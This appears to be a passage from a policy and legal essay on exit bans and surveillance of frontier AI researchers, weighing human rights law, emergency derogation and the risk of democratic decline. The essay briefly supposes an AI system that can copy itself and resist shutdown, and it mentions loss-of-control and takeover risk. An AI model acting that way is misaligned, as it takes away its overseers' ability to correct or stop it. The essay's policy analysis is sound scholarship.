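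After the Soviet Union collapsed, close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States. *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?* (Ganguli, 2014) compared papers the emigrants wrote in Soviet times with similar papers by colleagues who stayed in Russia. Once an author had moved, Americans cited that author's old papers more than the matching ones. The effect was stronger for papers that Americans could already read in translated or international journals, so the emigrants seem to have drawn attention to ideas that had been available for years. An AI researcher could likewise point a new employer to the few published methods that work.

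The wider benefits are less certain. Borjas and Doran's *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* found little evidence that the Soviet arrivals made existing American scientists more productive. This is consistent with the study of the chemists, where the gains came mostly from people new to the field. Both studies suggest that an emigrant's largest effect comes through students and so takes years to appear.

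### How quickly AI techniques reappear

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but any competitor could see from the release that the approach worked. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding tests, and published its own method. There is no public evidence that anyone from OpenAI took the technique to DeepSeek. A 2025 study by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers it could trace had studied and worked only in China. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models, which would have transferred information without any researcher moving.

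Experienced staff can also help a new company catch up quickly. Three researchers founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023: Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had helped build Meta's first Llama model. In September they released a model that, in the company's own tests, outperformed a Meta model nearly twice its size. A team without their experience would probably have needed longer, although Meta had already published much of the design. An exit ban would not have stopped them, because all three were already working in Paris.

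The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a gap of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks the models can complete.

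Other measures put open models further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a gap of 6 to 7 months, but only for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions and 4 to 6 months on public tests, which developers can more easily prepare for. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months.

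These figures measure how soon others match a result, whether through their own research, published papers, new recruits or training on a competitor's answers. Most of them suggest that a leading company's secrets keep it ahead for less than a year. A supporter of confinement could reply that the followers never quite catch up, perhaps because they lack some of the leaders' tacit knowledge. But the followers also have fewer chips, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so the figures don't show how much of the gap is due to people.

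### Rediscovery by outsiders

Confining researchers would achieve little if outsiders could easily make the same discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much hardware each had needed. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $250,000 at the prices Scher and colleagues cite. Google's researchers developed the transformer on a single machine with eight older chips.

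Barnett acknowledges that papers leave out failed experiments and often the larger tests that came later. He also studied only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. But researchers who had fewer chips would use them more carefully, so the estimate may understate what they could discover.

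*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites practitioners who say that larger experiments matter because many ideas that work on small models fail on big ones. A frontier researcher may remember which ideas failed in tests that cost her company millions of dollars. That knowledge could save a competitor a great deal, and she could pass it on in one phone call.

Confinement also works better for a closely held secret than for one that a whole department knows. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers relevant to frontier AI. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people know a method and each independently has a 2% chance of passing it to a foreign laboratory in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 87%, and an exit ban that halved each person's risk would reduce this only to about 63%. If just five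 people knew the method, the same ban would cut the chance from about 10% to 5%.

AI systems now also do a growing share of frontier research, which narrows what a government can achieve by confining people.

### What full containment would require

To close the routes that an exit ban leaves open, a government would have to monitor what researchers say and do at home. Scher lists 28 measures that could help to enforce a ban on frontier research, several of which would also help to detect someone passing on know-how:

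- Officials could interview researchers and give them lie-detector tests.
- Monitoring software could record what they do on their work devices, and companies could make them work in secure rooms without their own phones.
- Intelligence agencies could intercept their communications, follow their finances and question people close to them.
- Undercover officers could offer them illegal jobs to see who accepts.

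Scher prefers whistleblower protection, traditional intelligence work and automated code checks. He does not recommend adopting the whole list, and he warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression. He also informally estimates that criminalising the research would by itself cut effort on it to 1–10% of its former level. If that is even roughly right, most researchers would obey the law without intensive surveillance, and a government would need to find only the few who did not.

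Lie detectors are a poor way to find spies among AI researchers. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. Even on favourable assumptions about accuracy, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If officials tested a similar number of AI researchers, they would have to investigate everyone who failed or punish people on almost no evidence.

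Undercover job offers raise a different problem, entrapment. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because police officers had incited a man with no criminal record to supply drugs. An officer could pose as a recruiter to a researcher who was already looking for illegal work, but offering $5 million to every unemployed training lead might cause crimes that would not otherwise have happened.

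### Privacy limits on monitoring

Article 17 of the ICCPR forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. It does not list permitted aims, but the Human Rights Committee requires any interference to be reasonable in the particular circumstances, which includes being necessary and proportionate. The Committee's General Comment 16 (1988) also requires a designated authority to decide case by case. Intercepting the calls of a researcher who had agreed to teach a secret method abroad could meet this standard, but a government would find it much harder to justify intercepting the calls of everyone credited on a frontier model.

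Workplace monitoring is easier to defend because companies have good reasons to protect their systems. The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had opened a messaging account for customers at his employer's request. The company recorded his messages for about a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using its internet connection privately. The European Court's Grand Chamber said that an employer cannot "reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It held, by 11 votes to six, that Romania had failed to protect his private life because its courts had not properly checked whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

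A London AI company could probably satisfy this test if it told staff that software would check large file transfers, and if a person read a message only after the software flagged it. Reading everything a researcher wrote to her husband during lunch would be much harder to justify. Even the strictest workplace monitoring would not cover her own phone at home, which she could use to explain a method to a friend abroad.

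To monitor private phones, a government might use bulk interception, in which an intelligence agency collects large amounts of internet traffic and searches it. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber accepted that states may do this to protect national security, but found that Britain's system violated the right to privacy. This was because a minister, rather than a body independent of the government, had approved the warrants, and the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use. The Court also required analysts to justify any search term linked to an identifiable person, such as an email address, and to get approval inside the agency before using it.

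Under these rules, British intelligence could search foreign traffic for signs of a secret AI project. Analysts searching for 5,000 researchers by name would have to justify each search, and employment at a frontier laboratory would be a weak justification. Critics, including one of the judges, thought the ruling already allowed too much surveillance. A government that combined interception with workplace monitoring, interviews and an exit ban would also have to justify the combined effect of these measures on each person.

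### What an exit ban could delay

An exit ban would hardly delay the spread of a written method, or of advice that a researcher can give by video. It could delay the transfer of practical judgment about large training runs for longer, but how long would depend on who wanted to hire the researcher. A foreign company less than a year behind already has people who have led such runs, so losing one recruit might delay it by a few weeks or months, though this is a guess. A government with plenty of chips but no experienced staff would be in a position more like Iraq's, and might lose a year or more if it could not hire similar people elsewhere. If countries agreed to a halt and it worked, the delay could be longer, because few people outside the agreement could gain experience on large runs. But the confined researchers would also lose some of their skill without practice.

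Researchers take longest to transfer the ability to build up a whole field, as the émigré chemists helped to do in the United States and Qian Xuesen did in China. A travel ban of a few weeks would barely affect this transfer. To prevent it, a government might have to keep a researcher in the country for many years, but in *Soltysyak* the European Court found that a ban of about five years had already undermined the essence of the right to leave.

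## Whether an emergency or a risk of catastrophe changes the answer

Exit bans lasting many years might delay the spread of know-how longest, but they are also the hardest to justify under the ordinary limitation test. A government that feared a catastrophe might therefore declare an emergency and suspend the right to leave, or keep the right in force and argue that the stakes make almost any restriction proportionate.

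### How a state suspends a right

Lawyers call a formal, temporary suspension of treaty obligations a derogation. Article 4 of the ICCPR and Article 15 of the European Convention both allow one. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) and the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) explain the conditions:

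| | ICCPR, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | War, or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation |
| Proclamation | The state must officially proclaim the emergency | Not in the text, but the state must respect its other treaties, including the ICCPR |
| Measures | Only what the situation strictly requires | The same |
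| Notification | Immediately, to the other parties through the UN Secretary-General | To the Secretary General of the Council of Europe |
| Duration | Exceptional and temporary | No explicit rule that the emergency must be temporary |

In an emergency, a state can suspend the right to leave, though never the bans on torture and slavery. Romania, for example, derogated from freedom of movement under Protocol No. 4 during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ICESCR has no derogation clause, so a government that restricted work or research in an emergency would still have to rely on the covenant's general welfare clause.

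A government may not need to suspend rights under the ICCPR (a "derogation") to restrict researchers' movement in an emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee notes that the ICCPR already lets states limit movement for good reasons, and considers this generally enough even in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident. Suppose intelligence officers learn that a foreign laboratory will start a dangerous training run within a month and is trying to recruit one of twelve people who could make it work. The government could probably stop those twelve from leaving the country for 30 days without a derogation.

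If a state did derogate, it would have to show that the emergency strictly required each measure. The European Court of Human Rights asks, among other things, whether ordinary laws would have been enough, whether the measure was a genuine response to the emergency, and whether the state provided safeguards and kept the need for the measure under review. An exit ban that failed the suitability step would probably fail this test too, since no emergency strictly requires a measure that doesn't work.

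### Terrorism suspects in Britain

The leading European judgment on derogation is *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport. Its highest court ruled against the detention law in 2004. Of the eleven men who complained, two left for Morocco and France within three months of their arrest, but several others spent more than three years in high-security detention.

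The European Court accepted that there was an emergency, although Britain was the only member state to derogate and al-Qaeda had not yet attacked it at the time. The Court held that a government need not "wait for disaster to strike" before acting. An attack could have come without warning at any time, and the London bombings of July 2005 later confirmed the danger. Lord Hoffmann, alone among the British judges, had denied that terrorism threatened the life of the nation, because he thought such a threat had to endanger the country's institutions or its existence as a civil community. The European Court rejected that stricter reading.

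The Court still ruled against Britain. It agreed with the British judges that the government could not justify treating foreigners differently from citizens, and it found the detention of nine of the men disproportionate.

The judges thus deferred heavily to the government on whether there was an emergency, but much less on how it responded. A government that feared an AI catastrophe could expect similar treatment from the European Court of Human Rights if it could show that the danger was of a kind that counts as an emergency.

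### Whether a feared AI catastrophe would qualify

Human extinction would clearly threaten the life of the nation, but it is less clear that the danger is actual or imminent. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for AI that could automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. The earliest is now little more than a year away. The government could also argue that a loss of control might come without warning, like a terrorist attack, and that nobody could correct the mistake if waiting led to extinction.

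Its opponents would reply that in 2001 Britain faced an organisation that had just killed thousands of people and was planning more attacks. A superintelligent system does not yet exist, and nobody knows whether the next large training run would produce one. Under the Siracusa Principles, a state may not derogate "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". The opponents probably have the better argument as long as the fear is about where the technology is heading in general. The government's case would be much stronger if testers had found that a particular system could copy itself and resist shutdown, and its developer planned to train a more capable version within weeks.

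Duration is also a problem, because Scher and colleagues expect their halt might have to last for decades. The UN Human Rights Committee says a derogating state's main objective must be to return to normal, which is hard to reconcile with keeping restrictions until someone solves a scientific problem of unknown difficulty. The European Court is more flexible. It has accepted that the emergency in Northern Ireland continued for many years, and in *A. and Others* it did not object to a derogation that Parliament reviewed annually.

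But the Court also applies the test more strictly as an emergency becomes less intense. If a halt stopped the training of dangerous systems, the case for confining researchers would weaken each year. The government could answer that the danger had fallen only because of its restrictions and would return if it lifted them. That may be true of limits on chips, but to justify the exit ban, the government would need evidence that the ban itself, and not the other restrictions, was keeping the danger down.

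Legal scholars disagree about whether governments should use derogations more readily. Greene (2020) argued that European states should derogate openly for the COVID-19 lockdowns, because otherwise exceptional powers might come to seem normal. Applied to AI, his argument would favour openly declaring an emergency over quietly reinterpreting the right to leave. *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, however, argues that states already misuse Article 15 to derogate for long periods in entrenched emergencies. A declared emergency can last for decades, as in Israel, which has been under one since 1948. An AI emergency might be especially hard to end, because there would be no peace treaty or falling infection rate to show that it was over.

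Experts also disagree about the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Such disagreement does not rule out an emergency. A government would evacuate a town if a third of the engineers who inspected the dam above it thought the dam had a 10% chance of bursting.

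The engineers, however, would have measured the cracks in that dam and could compare it with others that had failed, whereas the AI researchers were judging an event without precedent. A court would probably accept that they were describing a serious danger, but it would want to hear from those who disagreed and to know whether the government believed its own warning. A government that cited a 10% risk of extinction to justify keeping researchers in the country, while helping its companies build larger systems, would have trouble presenting the exit ban as a genuine response to that risk.

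### The duty to protect life

Human rights law restrains governments, but Article 6 of the ICCPR and Article 2 of the European Convention also require them to protect people's lives. A government that ignored a serious danger from AI might therefore break that law.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a slow and global danger in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*. Four women and an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which causes heatwaves that are especially dangerous to older people. According to the Court's press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), the judges found by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life in Article 8. They did not decide whether the right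 to life applied. They dismissed the four women's complaints because none had shown that climate change affected her severely enough, but they allowed the association to sue.

Much of the reasoning would help someone who wanted stronger controls on AI. Switzerland could not excuse itself by pointing out that other countries produce most of the world's emissions. The association did not have to prove that Swiss action would have prevented the harm, because it was enough that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing it. The Court also said it would interpret "imminent" in light of the risk that climate change will have irreversible effects. A citizens' group could make similar arguments against a government that let companies train dangerous systems without oversight.

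The comparison is limited because AI has neither a comparable scientific consensus nor agreed targets. No government in the climate case disputed the findings of the UN's climate panel, and Switzerland had already accepted international targets for reducing emissions. The Court also gave states little freedom over whether to act on climate change but a great deal over how to do so. A government could therefore meet a similar duty on AI by limiting chips and large training runs, and a court would be very unlikely to order the government to stop researchers from leaving.

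The Court used the "real prospect" standard to decide whether a state had done too little for the people it should protect, so it would also be a mistake to use that standard to defend an exit ban. The duty to protect life gives the government a very good aim, but a state that restricts someone's freedom in order to protect others must still show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

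### The calculation of expected lives

If the benefit of a restriction is a lower risk of extinction, even a tiny reduction looks enormous in the proportionality step. Suppose an official estimates that an exit ban on 5,000 frontier researchers would reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which is one chance in 100,000. With about 8 billion people alive, the calculation is:

8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000 expected lives

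That is 16 lives for each researcher. Missing a father's funeral is a serious loss, but hardly anyone would say it outweighs 16 deaths. If the official's estimate is 100 times too high, the ban still saves 800 expected lives, and counting future generations would make the total far larger. Anyone who trusts the estimate will find it hard to object to almost any restriction.

The official might have reached that estimate by multiplying three guesses:

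1. There is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction.
2. If it does, there is one chance in 1,000 that know-how carried abroad by a researcher made the difference.
3. There is one chance in ten that the ban would have stopped that researcher.

Only the first number is backed by any survey of experts. If the second were one in a million, the ban would save 80 expected lives instead of 80,000, and the official has no study that shows which figure is closer to the truth. The suitability step also requires the government to support the second and third guesses with evidence. Russia lost in Strasbourg because it lacked such evidence, and describing its secrets as more important would not have changed the result.

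A defender of the ban could fairly object that a court should not demand direct proof, because nobody can run an experiment on extinction. The court could accept indirect evidence, such as records showing that foreign laboratories advanced much faster after they hired people who had led large training runs. A wide range of estimates for the total risk also does not prove that the effect of one measure is unknowable. Drivers know that seat belts help without knowing their exact chance of a crash. But that knowledge comes from many thousands of real crashes, whereas the effect of an exit ban on extinction is a guess about an event that has never happened.

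The ban might also increase the risk. It could stop a safety researcher from helping a foreign laboratory fix a dangerous flaw, or prompt a rival government to confine its own experts and abandon talks on a halt. Researchers who heard about the plan might leave before it took effect. If there is a 60% chance that the ban lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls to 16,000 lives. If the chances are instead 45% and 55%, the expected result is a loss of 8,000 lives. Higher stakes magnify the ban's effect whether it is good or bad, so a court cannot infer from the stakes which effect to expect.

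The same calculation would justify far more than an exit ban. If confining the roughly one million people who work for the relevant hardware companies reduced the risk by the same tiny amount, it would save one expected life for every 12 or 13 people confined. Many people would accept that exchange on the numbers alone. Imprisoning researchers would be even easier to justify this way if it reduced the risk a little further.

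Human rights law allows this kind of weighing for some rights but not others. In *A. and Others*, Britain argued that the right to liberty allows a balance between a suspect's freedom and the public's safety. The Court rejected this argument because the European Convention lists the permitted grounds for detention, and general balancing is not one of them. A government therefore could not detain researchers on the basis of the 80,000 figure without a valid derogation. The right to leave does allow balancing, but only after the government has shown that the measure works and that no milder one would be enough.

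Some philosophers defend a similar structure in morality. Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over ordinary arguments about the general good, and Robert Nozick treated them as limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the benefit to others. Nozick deliberately left open whether people may cross those limits to prevent a catastrophe. Absolute limits are hard to accept, since few people would let humanity die out to spare one engineer a month's confinement at home. But someone can accept overriding a right to prevent a known catastrophe without accepting it for a 1 in 100,000 chance of one. Derogation similarly requires an actual or imminent danger.

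### The vulnerable world argument

The calculation concerns a single measure. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), makes a broader argument that civilisation may need very strong policing to survive its own inventions. He asks readers to imagine that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would want to use it, and cities would be destroyed until governments could watch almost everyone. His argument has five main steps:

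1. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under the present world order. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
2. Three features of that order create the danger. States cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
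3. Milder remedies, such as secrecy, deterrence and control of materials, would each work against some inventions but not others.
4. General protection would therefore require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.
5. These take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react, so governments might have to build them before the danger is visible.

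Bostrom illustrates what the fourth step could involve by describing a society in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He does not recommend building such a system. He regards the first step as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says that his argument gives one reason for stronger policing, which other reasons might outweigh.

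*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, objects to the first two steps, arguing that few people want a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not inevitable. Bostrom answers the first objection by saying that a few may be enough, since even one person in a million would be thousands of people worldwide. On the second, he thinks technological progress is very unlikely to end altogether, but that avoiding particular dangerous lines of research can make sense. A halt to frontier AI would be an example of such avoidance. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

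Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, questions the third step. He argues that researchers could map possible technologies and identify many of the dangerous ones in advance, whereas Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Ćirković also worries that repression creates people who want destruction. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. A researcher whose government has kept her from her family for six years may become more willing to help its enemies.

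The argument supports exit bans on AI researchers less than it first appears to. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", because others can rediscover what one government hides, and an exit ban has the same weakness. Frontier AI also differs from the imaginary battery bomb because it still takes thousands of chips, which inspectors can find more easily than a person's intentions. If the main danger is a race between states, Bostrom doubts that watching citizens at home would help and thinks it might make conflict worse. The policing he has in mind would target acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Opposition to training a more capable model is not that widespread today, and opposition to visiting a parent abroad, which an exit ban would also prevent, never will be.

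Bostrom's more modest suggestions fit AI better. He thinks closer screening of applicants to the relevant laboratories could reduce the risk for the first few years, when a dangerous technology is new and only a small group of specialists can use it. A frontier AI company could adopt such checks without stopping anyone from leaving the country.

The fifth step is the hardest to answer, because a government that waits for clear evidence may run out of time. It could pass a law in advance allowing short exit bans on named people, with same-day access to a judge, and leave it unused until it had evidence of a particular danger. Bostrom considers the same approach for surveillance, building the system but keeping it mostly switched off, and admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built by a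 frightened government in a crisis. That could be right, but only if later governments, including ones the system's designers would never have trusted, kept to the original limits.

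## Whether strict controls would erode a democracy

The worry that later governments would ignore a law's original limits is part of a broader fear of authoritarian drift, in which emergency or security powers gradually spread beyond their purpose while the checks on those who hold them weaken. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To contain know-how, a government needs broad powers over researchers and the people around them.
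2. It uses those powers partly in secret, so parliament, the courts and voters struggle to check them.
3. Officials extend the powers to new groups and new purposes.
4. The powers outlast the danger that justified them.
5. A democracy that adopts strict controls is therefore likely to become less democratic.

Nobody has to plot a dictatorship for this to happen. Each official along the way could honestly believe that she was closing a gap.

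### How much power containment requires

Full containment would require a government to watch researchers at home as well as at the border. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the surveillance required also grows with time. Once one developer reaches a given level of capability, the cost of reproducing it falls fast, so a government trying to stop it from spreading must watch more people with less success. Toner imagines ever smaller amounts of uranium becoming enough for a bomb, until officials have to inspect anyone who owns a large plot of land. She would use the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

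In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan ask supporters of strict controls where they would stop, and whether they would accept limits on frontier researchers' movement between countries. If supporters cannot answer, Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for controls to keep growing as AI improves.

These critics mainly worry about criminals and terrorists misusing AI. Toner says her argument does not cover the risk of AI systems taking over, and she thinks limits on the largest computing clusters are more realistic. An international halt would also slow the fall in costs that her argument depends on. But if one country confined its researchers while others kept advancing, her argument would apply fully, because the government would be guarding knowledge that was becoming easier to find elsewhere.

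The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a state can protect very dangerous knowledge with narrower powers. The United States, Britain and France have kept nuclear secrets for more than sixty years without a general exit ban on their scientists. They have relied on security clearances, secrecy laws and control of uranium and plutonium.

Secrets still leaked. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. In 1975 he aroused suspicion and the firm moved him to less sensitive work. That December he went to Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and stayed to build its enrichment programme using Dutch designs. An exit ban might have delayed him, but the Dutch authorities already had evidence about him, so they would have needed to ban only him, not every centrifuge engineer in the country.

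### What secrecy does to oversight

The sociologist Edward Shils wrote *The Torment of Secrecy* (1956), a study of secrecy in a democracy, just after Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-communist campaigns. He defined secrecy as withholding knowledge under compulsion, with punishment for disclosure, and distinguished it from privacy, in which people choose what to keep to themselves. Shils thought a free society had to balance both against publicity, the open conduct of public affairs.

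According to Fukuyama's *The American Way of Secrecy*, Shils accepted that the Soviet threat was real but argued that the idea of hidden enemies shocked Americans more than Europeans because Americans were so used to openness. On this account, a security scare can damage both public debate and privacy, because the government hides more of what it does and people under suspicion have to reveal more about their friends, opinions and past.

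*Secrecy*, a history that a US government commission published in 1997, describes VENONA, a project in which American codebreakers, from 1946, read Soviet messages that identified spies inside the US government. The Soviet Union learned of the project through a spy, but President Truman apparently did not know of it, and the public heard nothing until the 1980s. Because the government withheld the evidence, some Americans saw traitors everywhere while others thought the accusations were invented. The evidence could have settled many of their arguments.

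The officials kept silent because publication might have ruined people whom no court had convicted, and because military leaders wanted to keep any advantage they had during the Korean War. A government that restricted AI researchers would face the same difficulty. If it classified its evidence that a training method was dangerous, voters could not judge whether the restrictions were necessary, and even legislators might have to rely on the agency that wanted the restrictions.

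### Loyalty screening from 1947 to 1956

In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty checks on all civilian federal employees. He had hesitated because he feared for their civil liberties, but his advisers wanted a programme and the Republicans had just won control of Congress. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* cites an estimate that officials screened more than five million workers from 1947 to 1956, leading to about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations. Together, these were about 0.3% of those screened, but many more people changed what they said and whom they met.

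Portside gives separate figures for the programme under Truman: 4.76 million background checks, 560 people fired, and 6,828 who resigned or withdrew their applications. The screening uncovered no spies. Its defenders replied that it had deterred spies, which is possible but hard to test. It probably deterred honest applicants too, especially those who had been politically active as students.

The loyalty programme is good evidence that powers spread. According to *Loyalty-Security Programs*, other agencies screened the armed services, defence contractors' staff, and maritime workers. The standard of proof also fell. From 1951, according to *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*, "reasonable doubt" about an employee's loyalty was enough, which in effect made employees prove their innocence. In 1953 President Eisenhower shifted the focus from loyalty to security, and officials used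 this to remove gay employees and heavy drinkers. The Civil Service Commission later reported that 8,008 "security risks" had left federal employment, but 5,912 of the cases had nothing to do with loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*.

Screening also became a way to assign political blame. The Week's *Removing 'the enemy within'* reports that the State Department lost most of its China experts after the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949. These experts had warned that the Communists would probably win, and their accusers treated the warning as sympathy for the Communists. An AI agency could make a similar mistake if it treated researchers who doubted the official estimate of the danger as security risks.

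The most famous person to lose a clearance was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. It cited his communist associations before and during the war, most of which officials had known about for years, and his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in April and May 1954, the Commission's lawyer questioned him using secret documents that his own lawyers, who had no clearance, could not read. The FBI had also been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

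The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed, four to one, the day before the clearance was due to expire. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision. She said in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) that the process had been flawed and had violated the Commission's own regulations.

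The decision ended Oppenheimer's influence on nuclear policy but did little to protect nuclear secrets. He still remembered what he had learned about the bomb, and although the government considered him too great a risk to advise it, it later let him lecture in France and visit Japan.

### Powers that lasted and powers that ended

President Wilson issued a confidential loyalty order in April 1917 and promised to withdraw it once the emergency passed. According to *Secrecy*, officials were still barring people from civil service examinations on loyalty grounds in 1921. Eisenhower's 1953 order remained formally in force until 2017. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, and within weeks officials used it to put at least 24 climate activists under house arrest during the Paris climate conference. The emergency ended two years later, but only after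 parliament had moved several of its powers into ordinary law.

Other powers did shrink or end. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the US Supreme Court limited the government's summary dismissal procedure to employees in sensitive jobs. A 1950 law let the US government detain suspected spies and saboteurs in an emergency, but no president used this power and Congress repealed it in 1971. The US also lifted most of its controls on encryption after researchers and companies fought them.

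*Secrecy* argues that the American government behaved with comparative restraint in the Cold War. In January 1920, federal agents arrested more than 4,000 communists in 33 cities. Nothing on that scale happened in the 1950s, even though Soviet espionage was real. Voters changed the governing party in 1952, and the Senate censured McCarthy in 1954. The loyalty programmes harmed thousands of people and narrowed public debate, but the United States remained a democracy.

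Drift is therefore a real risk, but a democracy can reverse it. Past reversals usually depended on someone with the means to fight the restrictions. AI researchers might be well placed to do this because they are rich and in demand, but their employers might quietly welcome rules that stopped staff from leaving.

### Studies of emergencies and democratic decline

Political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tested whether democracies are more likely to decline under a state of emergency. They compared records of declared emergencies in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 with expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute in Gothenburg, which showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. After accounting for other influences such as economic development and inequality, they found in *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) that democracies were 59% more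 likely to erode under a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%.

This is a relative increase. If two in every hundred democracies began to erode in a normal year, three and a half in every hundred would do so in a year under an emergency. Most democracies would not erode in that year, but the extra risk would matter if governments kept renewing the emergency for decades.

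It is hard to tell how much of the increase the emergencies caused. A war or an attempted coup can lead to an emergency and also weaken democracy directly, and a leader who already wants more power may declare an emergency to get it. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney cite Turkey, where President Erdoğan used emergency powers after the failed coup of 2016 to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. He had already been weakening his opponents for years.

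*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* finds little solid theory or evidence for the common claim that terrorism causes democratic decline. It tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state's security apparatus and corroding politics, and less through emergency powers themselves. If so, a permanent office with files on every frontier researcher could be more dangerous than a 30-day emergency order.

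A government can also rule by decree without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government issued numerous presidential orders that together amounted to this. A count of declared emergencies would miss much of it, so the link that Lührmann and Rooney found may not capture the whole problem. Their estimate also does not directly apply to AI controls, which would probably come through ordinary statutes and company rules.

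### Whether uncontrolled AI threatens democracy more

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse their proposed agreement, but argue that the present course is much more likely to end in authoritarian rule. They estimate that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A halt would give societies time to set up institutions to govern the technology.

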